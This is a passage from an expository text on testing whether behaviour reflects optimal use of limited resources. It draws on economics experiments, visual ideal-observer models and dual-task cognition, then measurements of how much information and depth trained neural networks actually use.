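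The test applies to every fixed limit. One well-known example is economist Christopher Sims's 2003 version of rational inattention, which caps how many bits of information a person's acts can carry about the true state. In the ball experiment, the answers carried about 0.09 bits at the smallest prize and 0.19 bits at the largest. If the cap is 0.19 bits, participants left about half of it unused at the smallest prize. Replacing the cap on bits with a fixed number of glances or mental simulations doesn't solve the problem, because participants would have had the same number available at the smallest prize.

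The theorist could still say that a larger prize enlarges the feasible set, perhaps because people become more alert when money is at stake. But if the set can change freely with the prize, each prize can have its own set with a single member, and the explanation is trivial again.

### The same price under several incentives

A more natural response is that looking carefully takes effort, and people make the effort when the reward justifies it. This is the costly learning hypothesis, in which a learner trades task loss against a cost of information that does not change with the incentives. A fixed limit is a special case where this cost is zero inside the feasible set and infinite outside it.

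Nobody observes the cost, so it might seem that the theorist can always choose one that fits. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, give a small example in which this is impossible. They use the conditions to study a neural network that detects pneumonia in X-rays, but the example is purely hypothetical. It has two problems with these losses:

| | Information from problem 1 | Information from problem 2 |
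|---|---|---|
| Loss in problem 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss in problem 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner's actual losses are 1 in problem 1 and 0.5 in problem 2. Using the information from problem 2 in problem 1 would have reduced the loss there from 1 to 0. A fixed limit can't explain why the learner didn't do this. A cost could, provided that the information from problem 2 is more expensive. Writing $K_1$ and $K_2$ for the two costs, the learner's choice in problem 1 was optimal only if

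$$1+K_1\le 0+K_2,$$

so the information from problem 2 must cost at least 1 more. But the learner did pay for that information in problem 2, where using the cheaper kind would have raised the loss by only 0.5. That was optimal only if

$$0.5+K_2\le 1+K_1,$$

so the difference in cost can be at most 0.5. No pair of numbers satisfies both inequalities. The theorist was free to invent any cost at all for any kind of information, and the behaviour still contradicts the account.

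If the top right entry were 0.7 instead of 0, switching in problem 1 would gain only 0.3. The fixed limit would still fail to explain the behaviour, but any cost difference between 0.3 and 0.5 would explain it.

Caplin and Dean had found the general condition in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2015). They called it no improving attention cycles. Take any loop of distinct problems $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_J$ that returns to its start, so that $m_{J+1}=m_1$. Then

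$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}G_{m_j m_j}\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}G_{m_j m_{j+1}}.$$

The condition requires that the total loss not fall when each problem in a loop gets the information the learner used in the next. In the example, the learner's actual losses add up to 1.5. Swapping the information between the two problems lowers the total to 0 + 1 = 1, so the condition fails.

If each choice was optimal given the costs, then $G_{mm}+K_m\le G_{mn}+K_n$ for every pair of problems. Adding these inequalities around a loop puts each cost once on each side. The costs therefore cancel whatever their values, which proves necessity.

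To prove sufficiency, we construct costs that make the behaviour optimal. Choose any starting problem and set the cost of its information to zero. For every other problem $m$, add up the changes in loss, $G_{mn}-G_{mm}$, along each chain of switches from $m$ to the starting problem, and set the cost of $m$'s information, $K_m$, to the smallest total. The condition on loops ensures that going round a loop cannot lower the total. Since switching to $n$ first is one of the possible chains, $K_m\le (G_{mn}-G_{mm})+K_n$, which is the inequality that optimality requires. Information that the learner never used gets an infinite cost. If the learner also passes the test of blanket replacements, these costs make all of its behaviour optimal.

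The coin predictor that is charged for memory shows how much the method can recover. It went from three symbols to eight when the stakes quadrupled. An observer who sees only its forecasts can rule out a fixed memory, because eight symbols would have lowered the average penalty by 0.017 at the original stakes. At the higher stakes, going back to three symbols would raise the penalty by 0.067. The observer can therefore infer that the charge for the five extra symbols is between 0.017 and 0.067 per toss. The true charge is 0.035, or 0.007 per symbol. Two levels of incentive thus give a range for the charge but not its exact value, and the forecasts don't reveal what the charge is for. Caplin, Martin and Marx call such an inferred quantity a pseudo-cost, since it need not match any physical resource.

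### Which human tasks break a fixed limit

In the human experiments, a correct answer wins a prize and a wrong one wins nothing, which makes the conditions very simple. Let $c_p$ be a person's accuracy when the prize is $p$, and $c_q$ their accuracy when it is $q$, which is larger. If the person uses their information sensibly, a fixed limit requires $p\,c_p\ge p\,c_q$ and also $q\,c_q\ge q\,c_p$, so accuracy must be the same at both prizes. A fixed cost requires only that swapping does not help overall:

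$$p\,c_p+q\,c_q\;\ge\;p\,c_q+q\,c_p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (q-p)(c_q-c_p)\ge 0.$$

So accuracy may rise with the prize but must not fall. These experiments paid in chances of winning a sum of money, and the predictions hold for anyone who prefers a larger chance of winning to a smaller one, regardless of how much they value the money.

Caplin and colleagues applied the test for a fixed limit to five tasks from earlier experiments. The accuracies below follow from the average winnings they report. A small p-value means the differences in accuracy would be unlikely if the true accuracy were the same at every prize.

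| Task | Accuracy at the lowest and highest prizes | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 of the 100 balls red? | 67%, 75% | Rejected, p < 0.01 |
| Are there more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes? | 63%, 68% | Rejected, p < 0.01 |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 48%, 71% | Rejected, p < 0.01 |
| Are three or four of the seven equations correct? | 83%, 84% | Not rejected, p = 0.38 |
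| Is the angle 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees? | 45%, 44% | Not rejected, p = 0.54 |

The dots and angles come from an experiment by Ambuj Dewan and Neligh, in which 81 people did both tasks. Each prize was a chance, from 1% to 100%, of winning $10 or $20. Each person saw each prize only once per task, so the figures for these two tasks compare the lowest quarter of the prizes with the highest. Counting dots produced the largest violation. If people had counted at the small prizes as they did at the large ones, their average winnings at the small prizes would have been 50% higher. For the shapes, the rejection held at all four levels of difficulty that Caplin and colleagues examined.

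These results pool the answers of many people, but pooling can't explain the rejections for the balls and the dots. The same people worked for small and large prizes, so if each person's accuracy were constant, the average would be too. But pooling could hide violations if some people improved as the prize grew while others got worse.

The angle task gives the strongest evidence for a fixed limit, since accuracy stayed between about 44% and 46% across the four quarters of the prizes. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people can check a count by counting again, whereas looking at an angle for longer may not improve their judgement of it. They also suggest that more effort might help, but that ordinary prizes are too small to make it worthwhile. The data fit both explanations. The coin predictor that is penalised for using memory is also unresponsive over a narrow range, as it would store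 exactly three symbols at any stakes from about 0.84 to 1.26 times the original.

The equations are weaker evidence. Caplin and colleagues point out that participants were already right more than 80% of the time with the smaller prize, which left little room for improvement, and that the experiment compared only two prizes.

Costly learning does better overall. Accuracy never fell as the prize rose in the ball, dot and equation tasks. In the shape task it fell from 69% to 68% between the two largest prizes. This strictly violates the condition, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The dips in the angle task were about as small.

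These results show that a theorist can refute the claim of a fixed limit without knowing what the limit is. This required an objective set by the experimenters and at least two levels of incentive. The results don't show that people weigh costs and benefits optimally, because common sense also predicts that accuracy rises with the prize.

### How much does an account rule out?

The conditions test behaviour that has already been observed, but they don't directly measure how bold the prediction was. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed an early measure, the share of all possible data sets that a theory can match exactly. Suppose a person's accuracy at each of four prizes could be anything from 50% to 100%, with all values equally likely. A fixed cost requires the four accuracies to be in ascending order, which happens by chance one time in 24. A fixed limit requires them to be equal, which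 has a probability of zero, so by Selten's measure it is as restrictive as a theory can be. Yet it would get the same score with only two prizes, although four equal accuracies are clearly a stronger prediction than two.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, proposed measuring how closely a theory can approximate random data, whether or not it matches them exactly. The theorist generates random behaviour $f$, adjusts the theory's parameters $\theta$ to fit it as well as possible, and records the remaining error $d$. A simple baseline rule with no adjustable parts provides the comparison. In the form that Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) use in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, restrictiveness is the ratio of the two average errors:

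$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}_f\big[\min_{\theta} d(f_\theta,f)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_f\big[d(f_{\text{base}},f)\big]}.$$

A score of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random behaviour no better than the baseline does.

We can calculate the score for an unknown limit and an unknown cost in a task like the ball experiment. Let the random accuracies lie between 50% and 100%, as before, and let the baseline predict 75% at every prize. With a single prize, both accounts fit any accuracy perfectly and score 0. With two prizes, a fixed limit fits best by predicting the average of the two accuracies, which leaves half of the baseline's squared error on average. A fixed cost fits perfectly half the time, when the larger prize comes with the higher accuracy. Otherwise it fits no better than the fixed limit, so its score is half the fixed limit's.

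| Number of prizes | Restrictiveness of a fixed limit | Restrictiveness of a fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

An unknown constraint can therefore explain any behaviour observed under a single incentive, but it explains less as the number of incentives grows. If a theorist replaces a limit with a cost after a failed test, the new explanation rules out considerably less behaviour, but it still rules out some.

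Fudenberg and colleagues tried the measure on cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people value gambles. For each of 25 gambles with two possible prizes, participants had stated the sure amount of money they considered equally good. The model has one parameter for how the value of money tapers off ($\alpha$) and two for how people distort probabilities ($\gamma$ and $\eta$). The baseline valued each gamble at its average payout. In the random data, the sure amount had to lie between the two prizes, and a better gamble could not be worth less than a worse one. Completeness, the companion measure, is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a model achieves on real data.

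| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha,\gamma,\eta$ | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| $\alpha,\gamma$ | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| $\gamma,\eta$ | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full model predicts people's answers almost as well as any model could, but it also fits random answers well, with less than a third of the baseline's error. Its success is therefore only modest evidence that it describes something specific about people. Fixing $\alpha$ so that money keeps its full value makes the model much more restrictive and reduces its completeness very little. The number of parameters doesn't fully account for these differences, since the two-parameter model with $\gamma$ and $\eta$ is both more complete and more restrictive than the other two-parameter model.

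The restrictiveness score depends on the gambles and on the random data. For gambles with three possible prizes, the full model's score rose to 0.50. When Fudenberg and colleagues drew the random answers from distributions close to the original one, the score averaged 0.30 but ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Their finding that the model is flexible is robust, as they say, but the range is wide enough that a single score means little without the distribution used to compute it. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports a score of 0.28 using the later averaging method and concludes that the model's good fit to simple gambles could reflect flexibility alone.

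The measure also works for prediction methods without an explicit formula. Fudenberg and colleagues give such a method noise-free examples from a random rule and see how closely it recovers the rule. They compared a language model that answered directly with one that could write and run code. The two were almost equally good at predicting people's valuations of gambles, but the one that ran code was considerably better at fitting random rules. Its good predictions are therefore weaker evidence of any built-in structure that matches human behaviour. A high score also needs careful interpretation, because a method that learns badly will fail to fit random rules too.

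All these scores let the theorist choose the parameters after seeing the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tests how well a theory does if its parameters come from earlier studies instead. The formulas of three theories of choice under risk excluded little on their own, but the parameter values in the literature excluded most of what the formulas allowed. With parameters drawn from the literature, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had after fitting. Expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, in which outcomes that fall short of expectations count for more, kept only 3%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from fitting. A theorist whose model has an unknown memory limit could run the same check by taking a range of plausible limits from other tasks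 and scoring the model's predictions across that range.

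## Can the limits of a human mind be measured before the prediction is made?

A theorist who estimates a limit from one set of observations and then holds it fixed can't adjust it to fit the next set. How much this helps depends on where the estimate comes from. In vision, much of the estimate comes from physics and anatomy. In studies of memory and decision-making, the theorist usually has to infer the limit from behaviour, which requires a model of the mind.

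### An eye with known optics

Light arrives in packets called photons, and the number that land on a given spot varies randomly from moment to moment, so even a perfect observer would sometimes confuse two faint patterns. The eye loses more information before any nerve cell processes the signal. The lens blurs the image, the tissue absorbs some of the light, and the cones, the receptors used in daylight, sample the image at a limited number of points. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, calculated how well the best possible observer could do with the information that remains.

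Suppose the observer has to say which of two equally common patterns, A or B, has appeared. The optics determine the average number of photons that cone $i$ should absorb, which is $a_i$ for pattern A and $b_i$ for pattern B. Because photon counts follow a Poisson distribution, an actual count of $z_i$ is $(b_i/a_i)^{z_i}e^{-(b_i-a_i)}$ times as likely under B as under A. Multiplying these ratios over all the cones and taking the logarithm gives the best rule, which is to answer B whenever

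$$\sum_i z_i\ln\frac{b_i}{a_i}>\sum_i (b_i-a_i).$$

A cone expected to absorb twice as many photons from B adds 0.69 to the left side for every photon it absorbs, while one expected to absorb equal numbers adds nothing.

Geisler fitted none of the model's inputs to the discrimination data. He took the eye's blur, its transmission of light, and the size and spacing of its cones from published measurements, some of them on macaques. The one input that came from human behaviour was the cones' sensitivity to different wavelengths, which researchers had inferred from experiments in which people matched coloured lights. Electrical recordings from macaque cones agreed well with the result.

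The best test came from Martin Banks, Geisler and Patrick Bennett, who measured the faintest striped patterns that two people could detect. The patterns had between 5 and 40 pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of visual angle, at three levels of brightness. The experimenters fixed the pupil at 2 mm and paralysed the eye's focusing, so that the real optics matched the model's. The participants were 20 to 30 times less sensitive than the ideal observer. But when Geisler lowered all the predicted curves by the same factor, about 25, their shapes were almost identical to the human ones. The randomness of light and the early stages of the eye can thus explain how sensitivity falls as stripes get finer and light gets dimmer, but not the overall level of sensitivity.

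The factor of 25 is a free parameter, equivalent to giving the ideal observer dark glasses that let through one photon in about 630. Because the same number fits every curve, it leaves little room for adjusting their shapes. Below 3 pairs of stripes per degree, however, human sensitivity levels off and then falls as the stripes widen, while the ideal observer's keeps rising. The agreement above 5 pairs per degree also depended on using patches with a constant number of stripes, which Banks and colleagues chose because people combine information over only a few stripes. In patches of constant size, finer patterns would have had more stripes, which would have helped the ideal observer but not the participants.

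Geisler argues that a poor fit cannot refute an ideal observer, because the ideal observer describes what physics allows rather than what people do. It only shows that later stages lose information. But a person who outperformed the ideal observer would show that its description of the eye is wrong, just as a loss below 0.20 would show that the coin predictor was not limited to three symbols. The further claim that people see as well as their optics and cones permit is easier to test, and the factor of 25 refutes it.

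The measurements describe the eye, not the task, so researchers can reuse them for other tasks. Beckmann and Legge (2002) extended the model to recognising letters in *Preneural limitations on letter identification in central and peripheral vision*.

### Two tasks at once

Researchers have no comparable measurements of the parts of the mind that choose a response. In *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints*, Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) estimated people's limits from their reaction times, using a method they call cognitively bounded rational analysis. The data came from four experiments by Eric Schumacher and colleagues. In one, participants heard a high or low tone and saw a visual pattern 50 to 1,000 milliseconds later. They pressed a key in response to each, and had to answer the tone first. People answer the pattern more slowly when it closely follows the tone, which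 is called the psychological refractory period effect.

The mind may have a bottleneck that lets it choose only one response at a time. Or people may be able to choose both responses at once but hold back the second to avoid giving them in the wrong order. Each explanation has a cognitive architecture behind it, a computer model of the mind's fixed machinery. David Meyer and David Kieras explained the effect without a bottleneck in an architecture called EPIC. Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, reproduced the same results with ACT-R, which has a bottleneck.

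Howes and colleagues reconstructed the ACT-R models with 12 different strategies for coordinating the tasks. All 12 predicted similar times when the gap was 1,000 milliseconds. When the gap was 50 milliseconds, in the hard version of one experiment, the predicted times ranged from under 500 to over 700 milliseconds. The good fit therefore depended on the strategy that Byrne and Anderson programmed in, not on the architecture alone.

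Howes and colleagues let the participants' pay determine the strategy. A correct pair of answers earned 200 points, minus one point for every 10 milliseconds of each reaction time. A mistake or a reversed order cost 100 points. In a simplified version, let $g$ be the average interval between the two responses, $s$ its standard deviation, and $W$ the points for a correct pair with no interval. If the interval varies according to a bell curve, the expected score is

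$$(1-p)\left(W-\frac{g}{10}\right)-100\,p,\qquad p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{s}\right),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a reversal and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $W=120$, the best interval is about 120 milliseconds for a person with $s=50$ and about 205 for one with $s=100$. People whose timing is less consistent should wait longer, and the payoff determines how much longer.

Howes and colleagues estimated each participant's speed and consistency from the trials with a gap of 1,000 milliseconds, where the two tasks hardly overlap. These trials came from the same experiments as the trials to be predicted, so they are less independent than separate single-task measurements would be. The researchers divided each reaction time into stages, such as perceiving, choosing and moving, in proportions taken from earlier EPIC models. For each person, they simulated 99 strategies, which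 differed in where the second task paused and for how long, and selected the one that earned the most points. This gave predictions for the four shorter gaps without fitting to those trials.

One experiment used a spoken and a manual response, so the two movements could not interfere. In its hard version, 17 of the 24 reaction times (six people at four gaps) were consistent with the predictions. One participant hardly slowed down at short gaps. This person had unusually consistent timing and answered the first task relatively quickly, so had little reason to wait.

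For the group averages, Howes and colleagues compared three sets of limits over the easy and hard versions of all four experiments:

| Assumed limits | Conditions predicted, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent timing | 2 |
| Inconsistent timing, and interference between hand movements | 5 |
| Both of these, and a bottleneck in choosing responses | 7 |

The five-out-of-eight result is the cleaner test because the researchers started with those limits. They added the bottleneck after seeing that the predicted times in some hard conditions were too short. They changed no other numbers, so the improvement is informative, but it still compares explanations of data they had already seen.

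All three versions could fail, and each did somewhere. With the original limits, the extra time people needed for the hard version should have shrunk by 82 to 142 milliseconds at the shortest gap, depending on the experiment, but it shrank by only 32 to 44. Two participants were slower than if they had done one task after the other. Of the 28 people who missed their best possible score, 20 clearly waited too long, which loses fewer points than waiting too little. Howes and colleagues suggest that some participants needed more practice, or that the assumed durations of the stages were wrong. Both suggestions are reasonable, but each is an auxiliary assumption that can be used to excuse a failed prediction.

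### One capacity for every task

The proposal by Bates and colleagues to measure every limit in bits needs much less detail about the mind's machinery to yield a prediction. Suppose a person's errors in reproducing lengths suggest a capacity of two bits, and the person then has to identify which of eight equally common tones they heard. For $M$ equally common options, an error rate of $e$ requires at least

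$$\log_2 M+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)-e\log_2(M-1)$$

bits. With eight tones and two bits, the lowest possible error rate is 14%, so the person should get 86% right. A score of 95% would require at least 2.57 bits and would contradict the estimate. A score of 70% would mean that the person was not making the best use of two bits.

This prediction has no parameters left to fit, but it assumes that a person's capacity is the same for lengths as for tones. The capacity is also hard to measure, because a person's answers may convey less information than the person could have transmitted. In the experiment with red balls, a capacity estimated at the smallest prize would have failed to predict the answers at the largest.

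### Many settings instead of one

*Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) identifies two other gaps in the standard theory of capacity. The theory assumes a fixed code, although experience changes what is easy for a person to store. It also accounts for the memory needed to store a description but not the effort of finding it.

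In their model, a learner represents a melody as a short program. "Go up three steps from D", for example, produces D, E, F, G. The learner keeps useful programs in a library, which makes later melodies that use them cheaper to store. It seeks a program with a low value of

$$d+\beta R,$$

where $d$ measures the errors in the reconstructed melody, $R$ is the length of the program given the current library, and $\beta$ is the weight on memory. Two more parameters limit how many programs the learner can consider and how far back it can revise its earlier choices.

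Ninety-six people learned and recalled segments of melodies, each about 15 notes long. Zhou and colleagues had no prior measurements of the participants' limits, so they first ran the model over a broad grid of memory and search settings without fitting them to behaviour. People responded more slowly at notes where the model starts a new program. The model also received by far the largest weight in a regression that used several models to predict which notes, right or wrong, people would recall.

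The grid prevents the researchers from choosing a single setting that happens to work. But the regression still used the behaviour being explained to estimate how much weight to give each model's predictions. Although the grid covers all the settings the researchers later obtained by fitting individuals, this doesn't independently show that people's limits lie within it. The programming language is a further assumption. A rising scale takes little memory to store because the researchers included an operation for it.

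Zhou and colleagues then fitted the settings to each person's recall. Their model gave the best fit for 53 of the 96 participants, ahead of four simpler models. With the settings fixed, they used it to predict how people would continue a melody, a task not used in the fitting. It again did better than the alternatives. However, the correlation between people's actual and predicted error rates was only 0.23, so the fitted limits accounted for about 5% of the variation in error rates between people.

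### Why a mind's limits are hard to isolate

In *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, Dimov (2020) argues that progress has been slow because even the simplest behaviour depends on most of the mind. A reaction time reflects several components at once, so researchers need a cognitive architecture to divide it among them. They might explain the same slow answer as a bottleneck if they use ACT-R, or as caution if they use EPIC.

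Even direct evidence that people handle two tasks one at a time would not show that they are unable to do both at once. Miller, Ulrich and Rolke (2004) calculated in *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing* that working serially is more efficient than working in parallel under a wide variety of conditions, so someone who could do both at once might choose not to. Howes and colleagues can favour a bottleneck only because they assume that people choose the most profitable strategy, which means their evidence for this limit depends on the optimality that the limit is supposed to help explain.

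Limits are also hard to measure because people differ. The participants in the dual-task experiments needed different delays, so a limit estimated from the group average could give the wrong prediction for most of them. Estimating each person's limit separately solves this but leaves fewer observations for each estimate. Howes and colleagues accounted for 66% of the variation between people in the experiment with a spoken response, but only 2%, 27% and 8% in the other three, where people differed less.

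Experimenters can easily change the task or the payoff. In *Identifying optimum performance trade-offs using a cognitively bounded rational analysis model*, Janssen, Brumby and colleagues had people type while tracking a target, and found that they switched between the two differently when tracking became harder. People adapted to the task, but their limits stayed the same throughout. Vision allows somewhat more control, since an experimenter can fix the size of the pupil. But nobody can remove a suspected bottleneck from a participant's mind and rerun the experiment, whereas an engineer can train otherwise identical networks with different amounts of a resource.

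## Which resources of a trained network are known exactly?

An engineer chooses a network's depth, width, precision and context length before training it. The design also determines two quantities that can be calculated: the number of parameters (the weights and a few other adjustable numbers) and the number of operations per token (the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes in one step). All six are nominal resources, meaning that the design fixes them and they can be known without an experiment. An effective resource is how much of a nominal resource the trained network uses for a given task, which can only be found by measurement.

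### What each number rules out

A network with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{Pb}$ possible settings. A million parameters at eight bits therefore hold at most eight million bits, so no training method could guarantee that such a network reproduces an arbitrary sequence of ten million coin tosses. This limit does not determine what the network stores or how close training can come to reaching it.

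Precision also limits each number separately. If the coin predictor stores its forecast in two bits, with the possible values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, it can't forecast 0.20, and the closest it can get is 1/3. With four bits, the values are 1/15 apart, so it can forecast exactly 0.20. A single level of precision may not describe a whole network, though, because engineers often train in mixed precision, using 16 bits for most calculations and 32 for the rest.

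With enough precision, a network whose last layer has a width of two can rank any possible next symbol first, however many symbols there are. A width of one is more restrictive. Suppose the last layer passes on a single number $x$, and the network scores each symbol by multiplying $x$ by that symbol's weight. If three symbols have weights of −1, 0.2 and 1, the first scores highest whenever $x$ is negative and the third whenever it is positive, so the second can never be ranked first. With a width of two, the symbols' weights can be points on a circle, and each symbol scores highest when the last layer's output points in its direction. The number of symbols that fit on the circle in practice depends on the precision.

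Depth limits how many successive steps, each depending on the last, a network can perform before it produces a token. Suppose a story describes a chain of eight family relations (Michael has a son, the son has a sister, and so on), and a layer can merge two neighbouring relations into one. Working along the chain takes seven layers, so a four-layer network can't do it that way. But it can still reach the answer by merging separate pairs at the same time, which reduces eight relations to four, then two, then one in three layers.

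The number of operations imposes a similar limit. Each weight normally takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with seven billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token, plus those attention uses to compare the token with earlier ones. That is too few to try all $2^{40}$ settings of a lock with 40 switches before writing the next token, although a shortcut might make that unnecessary. The parameter count doesn't always give the number of operations, because a "mixture of experts" uses only some of its weights on each token. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested one such design that used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

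Context length is the clearest limit. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a language model, accepts up to 130,000 tokens, and *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps only the most recent tokens that fit when an input is longer. The first 70,000 tokens of a 200,000-token input therefore cannot affect the answer. How the model uses the remaining 130,000 is an open question.

Even when a network's design is known exactly, a theorist has to consider all of it to work out the resource limits. Suppose each layer of a coin predictor can attend only to the current symbol and the two before it. With one layer, the network has a memory of $k=3$. A second layer combines three results that each cover three symbols, which extends the memory to $k=5$. A theorist who looked only at the attention window would derive the optimum for $k=3$ even if the network had two layers.

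Anyone can check these numbers for an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained weights. The developers of many commercial models publish the context length, which customers need, but not the depth, width or parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the missing parameter counts from how many facts the models can recall. These estimates may be reasonable, but they infer the limit from behaviour, as psychologists have to do with people, so they can't serve as an independent limit when explaining what those models recall. A constrained-optimality explanation also has to specify the environment, and developers often withhold the training data even when they publish the weights.

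### How much a parameter stores

Networks have been found to store far less than the storage ceiling allows. Allen-Zhu and Li invented biographies of up to 20 million people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. They trained networks with one million to about half a billion parameters on these biographies, then calculated from the networks' errors on the facts how many bits they must have stored. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3, almost regardless of depth and width. With 100 presentations, the best stored about 1 bit per parameter.

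Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the information stored, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A network that stores 2 bits in each 8-bit parameter stores a quarter of the maximum possible.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on data with no pattern to learn. Each sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048, so it contained exactly $64\times 11=704$ bits. The number of bits a network has memorised is the total in the data minus the bits still needed to encode the data using the network's predictions. As the data grew, the number memorised levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, with a range of 2.9 to 3.9 across 16 combinations of depth and width.

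Morris and colleagues also varied precision, training the same designs with 16 and with 32 bits per number. Doubling the nominal storage raised the average amount memorised by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. They call their figures lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best weights.

To see how much depends on the rate, take a network with seven billion parameters. Leaving out the name, one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contains 47.6 bits, so the number of biographies that fit is

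$$\frac{7\times10^{9}\times\text{bits per parameter}}{47.6}.$$

| Bits per parameter | Where the figure comes from | Biographies, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Ceiling for 16-bit parameters | 2,353 |
| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues, random sequences | 529 |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 294 |
| 1 | The same, 100 presentations | 147 |
| 0.7 | The same, rounded to 4 bits after 1,000 presentations | 103 |

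Even among the measured rates, the choice of rate changes the answer by up to a factor of five, and all of them are extrapolated from much smaller networks. The strict prediction is only that the network won't recall more than 2.35 billion biographies. If it stops at 294 million, that limit can't explain why, because seven-eighths of the nominal storage is left. To explain the failure by a lack of storage, a theorist has to use a rate measured in other networks. This is legitimate if the theorist does so beforehand, as Geisler did with the optics of the eye, and if the training conditions match.

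The rate may also reflect how well the network is trained. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrowest one-layer network that could learn every fact in a random list. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", with one token for each entity and relation. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, ten times as many facts required 5.4 to 5.9 times the width. When they searched the training settings more fully and presented each fact up to 40,000 times, ten times as many facts required only about six more units of width, beyond the smallest lists. The narrowest network that learned 49,920 facts had a width of 19.

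That network also shows why "the number of parameters" needs a definition. Its layer has 4,617 parameters, and researchers often count only these. On that count, the network stores 151.6 bits per parameter, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. This count leaves out another 316,000 parameters in the embedding table, which gives each token its own set of numbers. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest lists, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

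A network's width is a poor guide to how much information it stores. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but varied the numbers of entities and relations. The required width was 6 with 9,216 entities and one relation, and 46 with 144 entities and 64 relations. The second set of facts contains only about half as much information, because each question has fewer possible answers. But the network's embedding table is also far smaller, so the layer has to store more of the information. The two networks are much closer in total parameters, with about 56,000 and 36,000, and they store 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter.

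At a width of 8, increasing the depth from one layer to 16 raised the largest list that a network could learn from 730 facts to 4,850, or 6.6 times as many facts for 16 times the layers. The deeper networks typically needed 77% to 91% of the permitted training time, so Basareh and colleagues think longer training might raise their figures. Until someone tries it, it's unclear whether depth or training time limits these results.

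### How many layers do the work

A language model runs every layer for every token, but the layers don't contribute equally. Each one adds its output to a running total, which the next layer takes as input. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, on school mathematics problems, then repeated the runs with one layer skipped and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed.

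Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers and almost none on the processing of later tokens. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token rather than computing intermediate results for use elsewhere.

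They also found no sign that the model used more layers for harder problems, whether they measured difficulty by the grade of a mathematics problem or by the number of facts to combine. In a separate comparison of two Qwen 2.5 models, each layer of the smaller model corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth in the larger one. The larger model appeared to spread similar computations over more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) summarizes nine such studies as finding that many layers are redundant or make only small updates.

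Replacing the nominal depth with a smaller "effective depth" gives a number that depends on the definition used. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares three definitions. The first is the point where layers stop erasing information from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, and start strengthening what is already there. The other two decode the running total after each layer as if that layer were the last. One finds where the distance between the decoded probabilities and the final ones falls to half its maximum, and the other finds where the five most likely tokens begin to overlap sufficiently with the final five.

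Under these three definitions, a 64-layer Qwen model has effective depths of 46, 58 and 60 layers on school mathematics. Each figure changed by at most three layers on everyday sentences or competition problems. For one small model, however, the effective depth under the second definition was 75% of the layers on everyday sentences and 7% on school mathematics. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The cut-offs are also choices, so a theorist who picked a definition after seeing the behaviour would again have a free parameter.

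Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree about difficulty. They used family stories with two to ten relations and examined only the token that gives the answer. In some of the larger models, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. The pattern was clearer in models they had trained further on this task. Their evidence is better controlled than a comparison between everyday sentences and competition mathematics, which differ in many ways besides difficulty. Csordás and colleagues likewise found that small networks trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps. So the use of depth depends partly on training, and a figure from one network doesn't necessarily apply to another with the same number of layers.

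A low effective depth also doesn't show that a network falls short of its optimum. Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful to use half the layers to refine probabilities, since only the few most likely tokens matter in practical use. But the training loss rewards accurate probabilities for all tokens. If that loss is the objective in the account, the constrained optimum may require this refinement.

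### How much of the context is usable

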